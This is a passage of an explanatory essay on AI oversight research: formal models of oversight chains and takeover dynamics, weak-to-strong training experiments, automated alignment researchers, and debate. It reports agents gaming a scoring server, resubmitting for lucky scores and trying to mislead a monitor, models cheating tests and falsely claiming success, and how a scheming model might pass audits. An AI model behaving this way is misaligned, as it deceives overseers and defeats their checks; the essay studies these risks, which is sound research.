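where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a leak leaves the transcript looking exactly like a clean one, a superintelligent monitor can do no better than a coin toss. Sandbagging raises the same difficulty, because it consists in a difference between how a model performs and how it would have performed otherwise. Running the request a second time under different conditions helped a lot. Monitors that could see a real second run and had a rule for comparing the two were right 90 percent of the time, while those that had to imagine the second run scored 50.4 percent.

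The games also leave out collusion, since a Guard always tries to win, even against a model it helped to train. If each overseer after the first had an independent 5 percent chance of colluding with its successor, an eight-step chain would lose another 30 percent of its chance of success, while a single step overseen by the original trusted model would lose nothing. Collusion is therefore another reason to prefer short chains.

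### Oversight as a race

In the model that Engels and colleagues built, one mistake ends the chain. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI presents a different model in *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), whose main author is David Johnston. In that model, mistakes happen all the time, and the outcome depends on whether people and AI systems correct them fast enough.

The model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into two pools. Cooperative work supports oversight, uncooperative work undermines it, and each tends to produce successors that do the same. The division applies to tasks, so one AI system can contribute to both pools. Uncooperative work includes scheming and any other misbehaviour that a sufficiently good later audit would flag.

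The uncooperative pool grows in two ways. People and cooperative AI systems produce some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage and estimates at about 6 percent. Existing uncooperative work also reproduces itself, by default as effectively as cooperative work does. Overseers push back by detecting misbehaviour and fixing it. The share of misbehaviour they can detect is

$$O = \frac{m}{m+e}$$

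where $m$ is the accumulated stock of monitoring methods and $e$ is the accumulated stock of ways in which misbehaviour escapes them. Human and cooperative AI labour add to $m$. Uncooperative labour adds to $e$, and so does automation itself, because larger and more complicated systems are harder to watch.

The model contains a feedback loop that can run in either direction. While cooperative AI does most of the work, it improves monitoring, which keeps uncooperative work rare and leaves more cooperative AI to improve monitoring further. If uncooperative work becomes common, less labour goes into monitoring and more into evasion, so misbehaviour becomes harder to detect and spreads more easily. Human labour can't stop this for long because it stays constant in the model while AI labour grows.

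The model measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than by the calendar, so a fast takeoff follows the same path as a slow one in less calendar time. This greatly simplifies the mathematics, but it is doubtful as a description of oversight, since committees and investigations do not speed up just because AI research does.

### What tips the balance

EleutherAI's model assumes that 5 percent of AI labour is uncooperative at the start. This doubles the observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5 percent, which is based on OpenAI's monitoring and Google DeepMind's audits, because EleutherAI roughly guesses that developers detect half of all misbehaviour. With the model's central settings, the uncooperative share passes 10 percent when AI does about ten times as much work as people, and eventually settles near 25 percent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, though it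 acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

About a third of that 25 percent comes from uncooperative work damaging monitoring. If developers could keep fixing the same share of misbehaviour as they do today, the equations would settle at about 16 percent.

In *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control to AI?*, a companion essay, Johnston reports that the model tips from the balance at 25 percent into full takeover if uncooperative work becomes just 3 or 4 percent better at reproducing itself. Such a small change is enough because, if uncooperative work reached half of all AI labour and monitoring adjusted to that level, it would capture about 49 percent of new production. Its share would then fall only slowly, and becoming slightly better at reproducing itself would make the share rise instead. In the model, loss of control is stable once the share reaches 100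 percent, because no cooperative labour remains to build the monitoring that would push it back down. However, EleutherAI warns that its equations describe the dynamics poorly once uncooperative work is common. For example, a real uncooperative majority might attack its overseers openly, and the model has no equation for that.

The share would stay below 10 percent if leakage were half the estimate, or if uncooperative work were about 30 percent worse than cooperative work at reproducing itself. It would also stay below 10 percent if developers invested three times as much in monitoring or fixed known problems six times as fast. Faster fixing alone has limited value because developers can only fix problems that have been found. Even an extremely high rate of fixing would leave the share at about 8 percent.

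In EleutherAI's model, starting with a lower share of uncooperative work or more careful human developers does not change the long-run result. This conflicts with the reasoning behind the superalignment plan, which puts much of its effort into making the first automated researcher trustworthy. Under the assumptions of Engels and colleagues, oversight that succeeds at the first step is not later undone. EleutherAI's model has no decisive handoff, and a good first generation helps only if later ones keep finding and fixing their own mistakes. Which model is more realistic probably depends on whether a misaligned AI can do irreversible harm before anyone corrects it.

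EleutherAI also ran the model with many different settings to reflect its uncertainty. The share stayed below 10 percent in 35 percent of these runs. The rate of *observed* misbehaviour helps to distinguish these good runs from the bad ones. If the rate is no higher than today's when AI labour matches human labour, the chance of a good outcome rises to 60 percent, and if it is higher, the chance falls to 29 percent. But every good run has a bad one whose rate of observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of its own, so a low rate can't prove that oversight is working.

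The group models *AI 2027* as a sudden jump in leakage to 90 percent when Agent-4 arrives. Observed misbehaviour then rises sharply before it falls, because the new system needs time to learn to hide it. This supports the scenario's claim that OpenBrain would see warning signs, but it assumes that misalignment comes before skill at evasion. In the scenario, Agent-4 learned to look good to Agent-3 during the same training that gave it bad goals, so the warning might be much fainter. To hold uncooperative work to just over 10 percent at 90 percent leakage, OpenBrain would need to increase both monitoring productivity and the speed of fixes roughly 30-fold.

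Johnston puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions, mainly because they depend heavily on leakage and self-propagation, about which he has little evidence. Hardly any misbehaviour by today's models spreads to their successors, but his central estimate assumes that all of it does because he expects this to become more common. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spread this way, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5 percent. But letting leakage and self-propagation vary over time lowers the proportion of good outcomes from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent, because one bad period can do permanent damage.

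A count of uncooperative tasks would barely register a model that behaves well until it gets a single decisive opportunity. Johnston replies that lying in wait is already uncooperative, and that a good enough audit should find it. He also doubts that such a model could suppress the research that would expose it if it could sabotage only one project in 50. His doubt seems right for research that many teams can repeat, but less so for a single safety test that a release depends on.

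The mathematical model has passed one modest test. It predicts that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same older AI system, and Anthropic's published results show this pattern. However, a reader of the companion essay noted that a rising count means little unless the false alarm rate stays constant. Newer audits may just flag more harmless behaviour.

### Disagreements about the form of the race

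*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about using AI to check AI. It models alignment as a stock $\tau$ that changes at the rate

$$\dot{\tau} = B - \eta\,\Delta m$$

where $B$ is the alignment that comes from safety work and human training data, $\Delta m$ is the gap between what AI agents can optimise and what people can verify, and $\eta$ is how quickly that gap erodes alignment. AI verification becomes so cheap that it displaces human verification, and this raises $\eta$. In EleutherAI's model the same help from AI is what allows oversight to keep up. The two models differ on whether an AI checker adds real scrutiny or only replaces scrutiny by people, and neither has the data to settle that.

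EleutherAI's advice to triple monitoring also assumes that extra effort can change the long-run outcome. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model a fixed share of effort going to oversight and the rest to capabilities. They find that the size of the share almost never determines whether oversight eventually keeps pace. The outcome depends on the exponents in their equations, which describe the returns to research effort and how quickly further progress gets harder. If oversight research gets harder more quickly than capabilities research, oversight eventually falls behind whether it receives 20 or 40 percent of the effort. This result applies only to the long run, and a larger share could still keep oversight ahead for the years that matter most. Li and colleagues do not offer their model as a forecast.

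The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that anyone yet knows what such models should describe. His *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) distinguishes three things that AI systems building their own successors might produce: a much stronger version of today's AI; AI that acts independently in the physical world but still reasons in ways people can follow; and AI whose concepts people can no more grasp than a dog can grasp the choice between moving to Japan and moving to Turkey. He knows of no good argument for expecting one rather than another. The straight lines used by Engels and colleagues and the constant rates used by EleutherAI fit the first possibility best, because they assume that later systems will be more capable versions of earlier ones.

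Conitzer also argues that there would be a decisive handoff. If people fully automate alignment research, he says, building the automated researcher is the last alignment work they do, and they either got it right or they didn't. He calls relying on this a "Hail Mary" approach, though better than no automated alignment process at all. EleutherAI's equations allow for later correction, but if people have left the process, AI systems have to make all the corrections, and the reliability of those systems depends on the same last piece of human work.

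## Experiments in which a weaker model trains a stronger one

Researchers have to assume how well a weak overseer performs in a formal model, but they can measure it directly when the overseer's job is to supply the training signal. OpenAI's superalignment team published such a measurement in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023), five months after announcing its plan. Because no superintelligence existed for people to supervise, the team used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superintelligence. Leike, Sutskever and Aschenbrenner were among the paper's authors.

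### How much a weak teacher can draw out

Burns and colleagues began by training a small model on the correct answers to a task. This model then labelled new examples, getting some of them wrong, and a much larger model trained on its labels without seeing the correct answers. To find out how well the larger model could have done, the researchers also trained a copy of it on the correct answers, and they called that copy's score the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

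$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the ceiling is 90 percent, a student that gets 75 percent right has recovered half of the gap, which is a PGR of 0.5. A student that copies all of the teacher's answers, including the mistakes, has a PGR of 0.

Although the student has only the teacher's labels to go on, it may do more than copy them, because a large language model has already learned a great deal from reading text. If it can write complicated code, for example, it probably has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher then only has to show the student which part of its existing knowledge to use.

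The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing, though by very different amounts. On 22 language tests, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, PGR stayed above 0.2 even with very weak teachers and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, PGR could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size but was almost zero with the smallest teachers.

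The results were worst when the model had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2, even when the gap between the weak and strong models was fairly small. This is discouraging because a model that makes such predictions, called a reward model, supplies the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Of the three kinds of task, this one is closest to what a developer would want from a weak overseer.

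Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping. In chess, the smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a still larger one, which taught the final student. This worked clearly better than having the smallest model teach the final student directly, especially when that student was very large. But in early trials, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tests and not at all with reward models. Chess was the only task where PGR fell as the gap between teacher and student widened, so smaller steps had the most room to help there.

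### Letting the student overrule its teacher

A student that trains for long enough on a teacher's labels will learn the teacher's mistakes, and with unlimited data it should copy the teacher exactly. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this when the gap between student and teacher was large: the student's accuracy rose at first, then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 for reward models and 0.15 on the language tests. But finding that moment requires the correct answers, which the overseer of a superintelligence wouldn't have.

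Burns and colleagues found a better remedy for the language tests. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which normally rises when the student's answer departs from the teacher's label. They added a second term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer contradicts the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the added term raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With it, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 after being taught by a model about as capable as GPT-2. The same term slightly hurt smaller students, and none of the methods the team tried worked for every task.

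For reward models, training the student on the text of the chatbot answers before the main training, with people's preferences removed, raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. This was perhaps because the student became more familiar with the kind of text it had to judge.

Burns and colleagues say their experiment may be easier than the real problem in two ways. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. If people train such a model, it may learn to give the answers a person would give, including the wrong ones. Small language models make odder mistakes, which were hard for the large students to copy. Larger students repeated their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to memorise them.

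The other difference is that people had already written about most of these tasks. GPT-4 had almost certainly read simple science questions like those in one of the tests, along with their answers, but no text demonstrates a skill that no person has. The researchers partly checked whether this mattered by using images. AlexNet, an old image classifier, taught a newer vision model that had learned from pictures without labels, and the student still did much better than its teacher. So a weak teacher can draw out some abilities that a model never saw anyone demonstrate, though recognising objects in pictures is not a superhuman ability.

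### Why a student can beat its teacher

Later theory explains part of the improvement by what the student cannot learn. Charikar and colleagues proved the basic result in 2024 for tasks where the answer is a number. Picture all the sets of answers a student could learn to give as a region of space, with the teacher's answers at a point outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region that is nearest to the teacher. If the region contains the correct answers and is convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), then

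$$\lVert f - s\rVert^2 \le \lVert f - w\rVert^2 - \lVert s - w\rVert^2$$

where $f$ stands for the correct answers, $w$ for the weak teacher's and $s$ for the student's. Each squared distance measures error or disagreement. The student's error is therefore smaller than the teacher's by at least as much as the two still disagree after training. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the remaining disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student does better because it is unable to reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes.

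This makes it more worrying that future models may be able to predict exactly what a person would say. Such a model could reproduce all of a person's mistakes, so the teacher's point would lie inside the region and the guaranteed improvement would be zero.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extend the result to a different measure of disagreement, with an added assumption about the models' confidence. They also prove a limit for tasks where the model chooses between categories. If $d$ is the average divergence between two sets of predictions and $C$ is a constant, then

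$$d(f,w) - C\sqrt{d(w,s)} \;\le\; d(f,s) \;\le\; d(f,w) + C\sqrt{d(w,s)}$$

The student can be much better than its teacher only if the two disagree a lot, but ordinary training pushes the student to agree. This helps explain why Burns and colleagues had success with a loss term that encourages disagreement. But the amount of disagreement limits the performance gap in both directions, so a student that disagrees a lot could also be much worse than its teacher.

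Yao and colleagues find a similar limit for calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A student that closely imitates its teacher also takes on the teacher's calibration, good or bad. In a chain of overseers, overconfidence could therefore pass from one generation to the next, and an overconfident overseer might fail to refer doubtful cases to a person.

### Nine agents look for a better method

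In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, AI agents took over the search for ways to train a strong model with a weak one. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They could submit predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and receive a performance gap recovered (PGR) score. Leike was again a co-author.

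The main task was predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task that had gone worst in 2023. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. A PGR of 0.97 means that the student did almost as well as a copy trained on the correct answers, not that it was right 97 percent of the time.

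The agents made more progress when people gave each one a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without these directions, they soon converged on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers. A fixed workflow made them perform worse because it led them to run full experiments before testing their ideas in small ones.

Several of the best methods relied heavily on the student's own knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that consistently separated better answers from worse ones, and gave less weight to teacher labels that conflicted with that pattern. It then adjusted the student until the student preferred the same answer regardless of the order in which the two appeared. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, used signs such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agreed to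 estimate where the teacher was likely to be wrong. It combined the two models' predictions into new labels, trained the student on them, and used the improved student to correct the labels again.

The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop them, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 at judging computer code, which Anthropic notes is still twice what the researchers' own methods achieved. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It depended on the student's first guesses, which were much poorer for code, so it had less knowledge to draw out.

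Wen and colleagues also adapted a method to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by only half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, which was not the best. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the best method would have worked. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking for the model's preferences was too simple, because it had to choose A or B without any reasoning, and that its answers were too uncertain to correct the labels.

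### How the agents gamed the score

Besides picking the most common answer to each mathematics problem, the agents took shortcuts when judging whether code was correct. They wrote tests, ran the code and used the results. They also worked out which AI model had written each piece of code and which models tended to write correct code.

The agents even extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent could submit its predictions, change one and resubmit, and if the score went up, the new answer was right. The agents did this with the five answers they were least sure of. If the test had 1,000 questions and the ceiling were 20 percentage points above the teacher, each additional correct answer would raise PGR by 0.005, so the five answers would add at most 0.025, a small part of the jump from 0.23 to 0.97.

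Unlimited attempts probably inflate a score more than five stolen answers do. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model many times from different random starting points, kept whichever scored best, used it to train the next model, and repeated the process. Capping submissions prevented this only when the cap was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers hadn't predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

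Wen and colleagues disqualified the entries that cheated, but the 0.97 still comes from a test that the agents could consult as often as they wanted. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence that the best method works, because the agents had developed it on a different task. The researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's view that evaluating research is easier than doing it, at least when the research has a numerical score.

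### Claude Sonnet 5 trains a stronger Claude

April's experiment paired a weak teacher with a strong researcher, Claude Opus 4.6, which was far more capable than either of the models it was studying. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) includes an experiment in which the researcher is weaker than the model it trains. Chen and colleagues revised the paper after its first release to make its claims more cautious. They removed "Reliably" from the title, described the methods as "largely preserving" general capability rather than preserving it, and cut a claim that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The results of the weaker-researcher experiment are the same in both versions.

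In most of the study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to avoid ten failures, one at a time. Each method was scored by the share of the "safety gap" it closed, which is the difference between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap (for flattery) to 96 percent (for exploiting loopholes in a task). They also worked on a benchmark hidden from the agents and on larger models. They beat the proposals of 28 experienced human researchers, but the conditions were unequal. Each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts.

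Chen and colleagues' qualifier "largely" is warranted, because the models became worse at following precise instructions after all ten of the chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The methods still passed the capability check because, with only 200 test prompts, it couldn't reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

The study also shows that improvement on one benchmark may not carry over to others. When agents used a single benchmark to improve resistance to hidden malicious instructions, they closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the resulting model closed 2 percent of the gap on one and did worse than before on the other. The main experiments reduce this problem by scoring each failure on three to five benchmarks.

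For the experiment with a weaker researcher, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to train. The early version had received some initial training with alignment-related examples but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the early Opus 4.8 scores 158, a gap of about seven weeks of progress at the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

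Sonnet 5 could write or collect training examples but couldn't change how the training worked. It had to reduce all ten failures together. After each attempt, an automated audit called Petri held difficult conversations with the trained model and graded its behaviour. If $k$ of the ten failures improved, and $c_i$ is the share of the gap closed on the $i$th of them, the score was

$$\frac{k}{10}\,(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k}$$

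The total score can hide failures on which the gap barely closed. Closing 81 percent of the gap on eight failures and none of it on the other two gives almost the same score as closing 65 percent on all ten.

Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, increased signs that the model knew it was being tested, or made it refuse more harmless requests. In a similar run on an open model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48 percent, partly by refusing harmless requests. The best attempt that passed every check reached 22 percent.

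In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set closed 65 percent of the gap, against 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. That set contained about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. By comparison, the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers for this stage of training. Anthropic describes the method as about 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure.

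These comparisons favor Sonnet 5. It chose its examples to do well on this particular audit, whereas Anthropic's production training has to prepare a model for much more than ten failures. In the experiments on small models, the researchers used Petri only as a final test, not to choose the method. Here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65 percent is the best of more than 50 attempts at a known target. The result still shows that a slightly weaker model can find useful training data for a stronger one with little human help. It doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could judge whether Opus 4.8 was aligned, because it relied on the audit for that.

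Chen and colleagues had another copy of Opus 4.8 read the agents' transcripts, and it found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten attempts the agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data, and in eight they tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reports as its best. The count seems to cover only Opus 4.8's work on small models, not the Sonnet 5 experiment. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down what it is trying to do.

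### What the 2023 plan needs from a weak teacher

These experiments all depend on a trustworthy score. Calculating a PGR requires a ceiling, and finding the ceiling takes a model trained on correct answers. For a task beyond human ability, the developer wouldn't know whether a training method had recovered a tenth of the gap or nearly all of it. The developer could measure the method on easier tasks, but the result might not carry over. The agents' best method had half as high a PGR on code as on mathematics, and a different method produced no clear gain on Sonnet 4.

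The plan also needs the training to work repeatedly. Of these experiments, only the bootstrapping trials by Burns and colleagues involved a chain, and the chain clearly helped only in chess. A simple calculation shows what a chain would require. Suppose each new model's ceiling is $g$ points above the last one's, and training by the previous model always recovers a share $r$ of the gap between that model's actual score and the new ceiling. After many generations, the newest model falls short of its ceiling by

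$$g\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

The shortfall settles at a quarter of a generation's progress if $r$ is 0.8, at one generation if $r$ is 0.5, and at nine generations if $r$ is 0.1, the value Burns and colleagues usually found for reward models. This is more hopeful than a chain in which any single failure is final, because each student recovers some of what its teacher missed. But the calculation assumes that $r$ stays the same as the gap widens. In chess, $r$ fell as the gap widened, and if it fell quickly enough, the shortfall would keep growing.

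A harder problem is that the most effective methods rely on the student's judgment. The term that Burns and colleagues added to the loss reinforces the student's answers even when the teacher disagrees, and several of the agents' methods give less weight to labels that conflict with answers inferred from the student's own computations. This makes sense when the student knows more than the teacher and has no reason to mislead anyone. If the student has goals of its own, the same methods could reinforce its answers in cases where the teacher was right to disagree.

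None of the studies tested a student trying to resist its training. The models Burns and colleagues used had learned only to predict text, and nothing in the August study suggests that the early Opus 4.8 was scheming. An adversarially misaligned model might learn to behave as the audit required while keeping its goals, and could then score just as well. The check for awareness of testing offers limited protection because it looks for signs of that awareness in what the model says, so a model that recognised the audit but didn't mention it would pass.

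The August study concerns failures that people had already learned to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which would leave an automated researcher with no score to improve. Other failures might appear only after days of work, so each experiment would take far longer than the half hour of training that the agents' methods needed on small models. Capabilities research usually gets faster feedback, and alignment could fall behind for that reason alone. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which an automated researcher would need to become good at research.

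Leike and his colleagues at Anthropic hope that better weak-to-strong methods will help with work that is harder to score. For example, a person or a weaker model could give imperfect judgments of how well Claude plans a research project, and training on those judgments would draw out what Claude already knows about planning one well. This would be close to what the 2023 plan proposed. So far, though, the evidence comes from tasks with answers that someone could check, and nobody can calculate a PGR for research judgment until people agree on which judgments are good.

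## Whether a weaker judge can verify a stronger model's work

Leike's case for the 2023 plan depends on work being easier to check than to do, which is plainly true in some fields. For example, a proof checker is a program that confirms that each line of a formal mathematical proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. It works without any insight into the proof, so it can check a brilliant AI's proof as well as a student's. A test suite similarly checks software by running it on many inputs and comparing the results with the right answers.

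Proof checkers and tests can't show whether people asked for the right thing. A theorem may not mean what its readers think, and a program can pass every test but fail on an input that nobody tried. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI models argued about whether programs were correct, and the arguments exposed mismatches between a coding benchmark's instructions and its tests.

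A model can also reach a correct answer by the wrong method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of a model that solves a science problem by bisection, repeatedly halving a range of numbers until it narrows to the answer. Every step is sound, but the model has skipped the analysis that the problem was supposed to test. A checker that looked for faulty steps therefore detected such shortcuts poorly, and only about 42 percent of its alarms were right. AI judges that looked for shortcuts directly tended to miss them on problems that were too hard for the judges.

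For some tasks, checking is harder than doing. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. These exceptions came up in Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, but he did not think they applied to alignment research.

Carlsmith agrees about experimental alignment research, which he thinks looks much like normal science, a kind of work people have a good record of evaluating. He is less hopeful about conceptual work. Even experiments face an unusual obstacle, which *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes as a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. The most direct way to learn whether a model would seize power is to give it the chance, so researchers have to use safer tests and judge how much those reveal.

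### How honest research could mislead everyone

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, make this kind of judgment the centre of their argument against relying on automated alignment research. They describe a bootstrapping chain that begins with Agent 0, which people have somehow confirmed is not scheming. At each step, Agent N and its human colleagues study Agent N+1 and estimate

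$$P(\text{Agent } N{+}1 \text{ is not scheming} \mid \text{evidence})$$

Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People do less of the research with each new agent, until their role resembles that of a funder reading the results of its grants.

The chain can fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research. It can also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next model, but then people at least know they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a less obvious failure that can happen even without scheming, in which everyone concludes that a misaligned model is safe because no one notices serious errors in the research.

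One argument starts from the fuzzy tasks in alignment research. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though it is difficult to define exactly what makes it one. The tasks that are hard to supervise are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much larger one. Whole scientific fields have made mistakes of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to drop the idea. Physicists could correct their mistake because they could keep testing, but an alignment researcher who wrongly approves a dangerous model may not get another attempt.

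Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be harder to find. Some will be mistakes no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI systems also produce far more work for people to review, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

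Training makes verification harder, because it removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the others. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. If each round of training eliminates the errors they catch, about 41 errors remain after two rounds, nearly all of them subtle. Reviewers would then catch only 11 percent of the remaining errors. The number of errors they see would have fallen by 91 percent, but the actual number would have fallen by only 59 percent.

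Bowkis and colleagues point to signs of the problem in current models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of cases. People can still catch most such behaviour fairly easily, so these figures measure how often models misreport their work, not how often the misreporting goes undetected.

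### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each presenting evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming and all relying on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Someone who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident.

To see how much this can matter, suppose people initially think Agent N+1 is as likely as not to be scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.1 percent. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is false, and that a schemer would then pass every test. The chance becomes

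$$\frac{L}{1+L}, \qquad L = 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1$$

which is 9.2 percent. A hundred more papers built on the same theory would lower it only to 9.1 percent. The agents might produce those papers in an afternoon, and the growing pile would look like growing evidence. Similar models may also make similar mistakes, which would add to the correlation.

### Possible replies and remedies

A more optimistic reader could reply that people will keep evaluating the most important results for some time, and can change an agent's instructions when they notice a recurring fault. Many of the small judgments in a research project also make little difference to its conclusion. Both points seem right, but they help most with errors that people can recognise, and Bowkis and colleagues are worried about the ones people would miss.

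Difficulty with fuzzy tasks should also slow down AI capabilities research and work in many other fields, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to solve the problem. But Carlsmith cautions that errors in other fields may be less dangerous than errors in alignment, and that a general solution might arrive too late in an intelligence explosion to help alignment.

People already use AI for some fuzzy work. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Claude does most of his team's transcript reading, and that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. Passing shows that Claude can produce ideas that good researchers like, but Bowkis and colleagues distrust researchers' approval as a signal.

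One of the two kinds of remedy Bowkis and colleagues discuss is to train agents on tasks people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then use what it has learned to design a better test. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict the wrong thing.

The other remedy is better oversight, usually by breaking a hard judgment into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are ready, since some of the smaller judgments will still be fuzzy and somebody has to combine the answers while accounting for how they are correlated. They suggest trying new methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or on finished research projects that are too recent for the AI to have read about. Another suggestion is to have agents replace a large body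 of research with a few new studies that capture what it found. People could check these more easily and would have less correlated evidence to combine.

### How debate could help a weak judge

Debate is the best-known way of breaking up a hard judgment. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed it in 2018. As in the Debate game that Engels and colleagues ran, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and training rewards each of them for winning. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a bad answer, because the opponent has a reason to point it out. (Irving is also one of Bowkis's co-authors, so at least one critic of relying on debate knows it well.)

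*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes one line of the trace, where the function calls a library of existing code. The dispute eventually narrows to which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without reading the rest of the program.

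Debate can save the judge a huge amount of work. If each claim depends on ten smaller ones and the argument goes six levels deep, it rests on a million basic claims. The judge has to check only one of them, but the debaters must be able to find the right one to check.

A dishonest debater can take advantage of this by making an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Suppose that a debater says a very large number is prime, when in fact it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Quick tests can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters may know that one of the claims is false. Finding out which one, however, means factoring the number, and that may be beyond any computer. An honest opponent who picks a range at random has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance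 of being right. (Here the judge could run the quick test too, but most questions have no such shortcut.)

This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early debate experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the debaters' tasks in response. One debater, the prover, still breaks the argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each claim is. The prover must then choose an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover can't find a bad estimate, the estimator wins.

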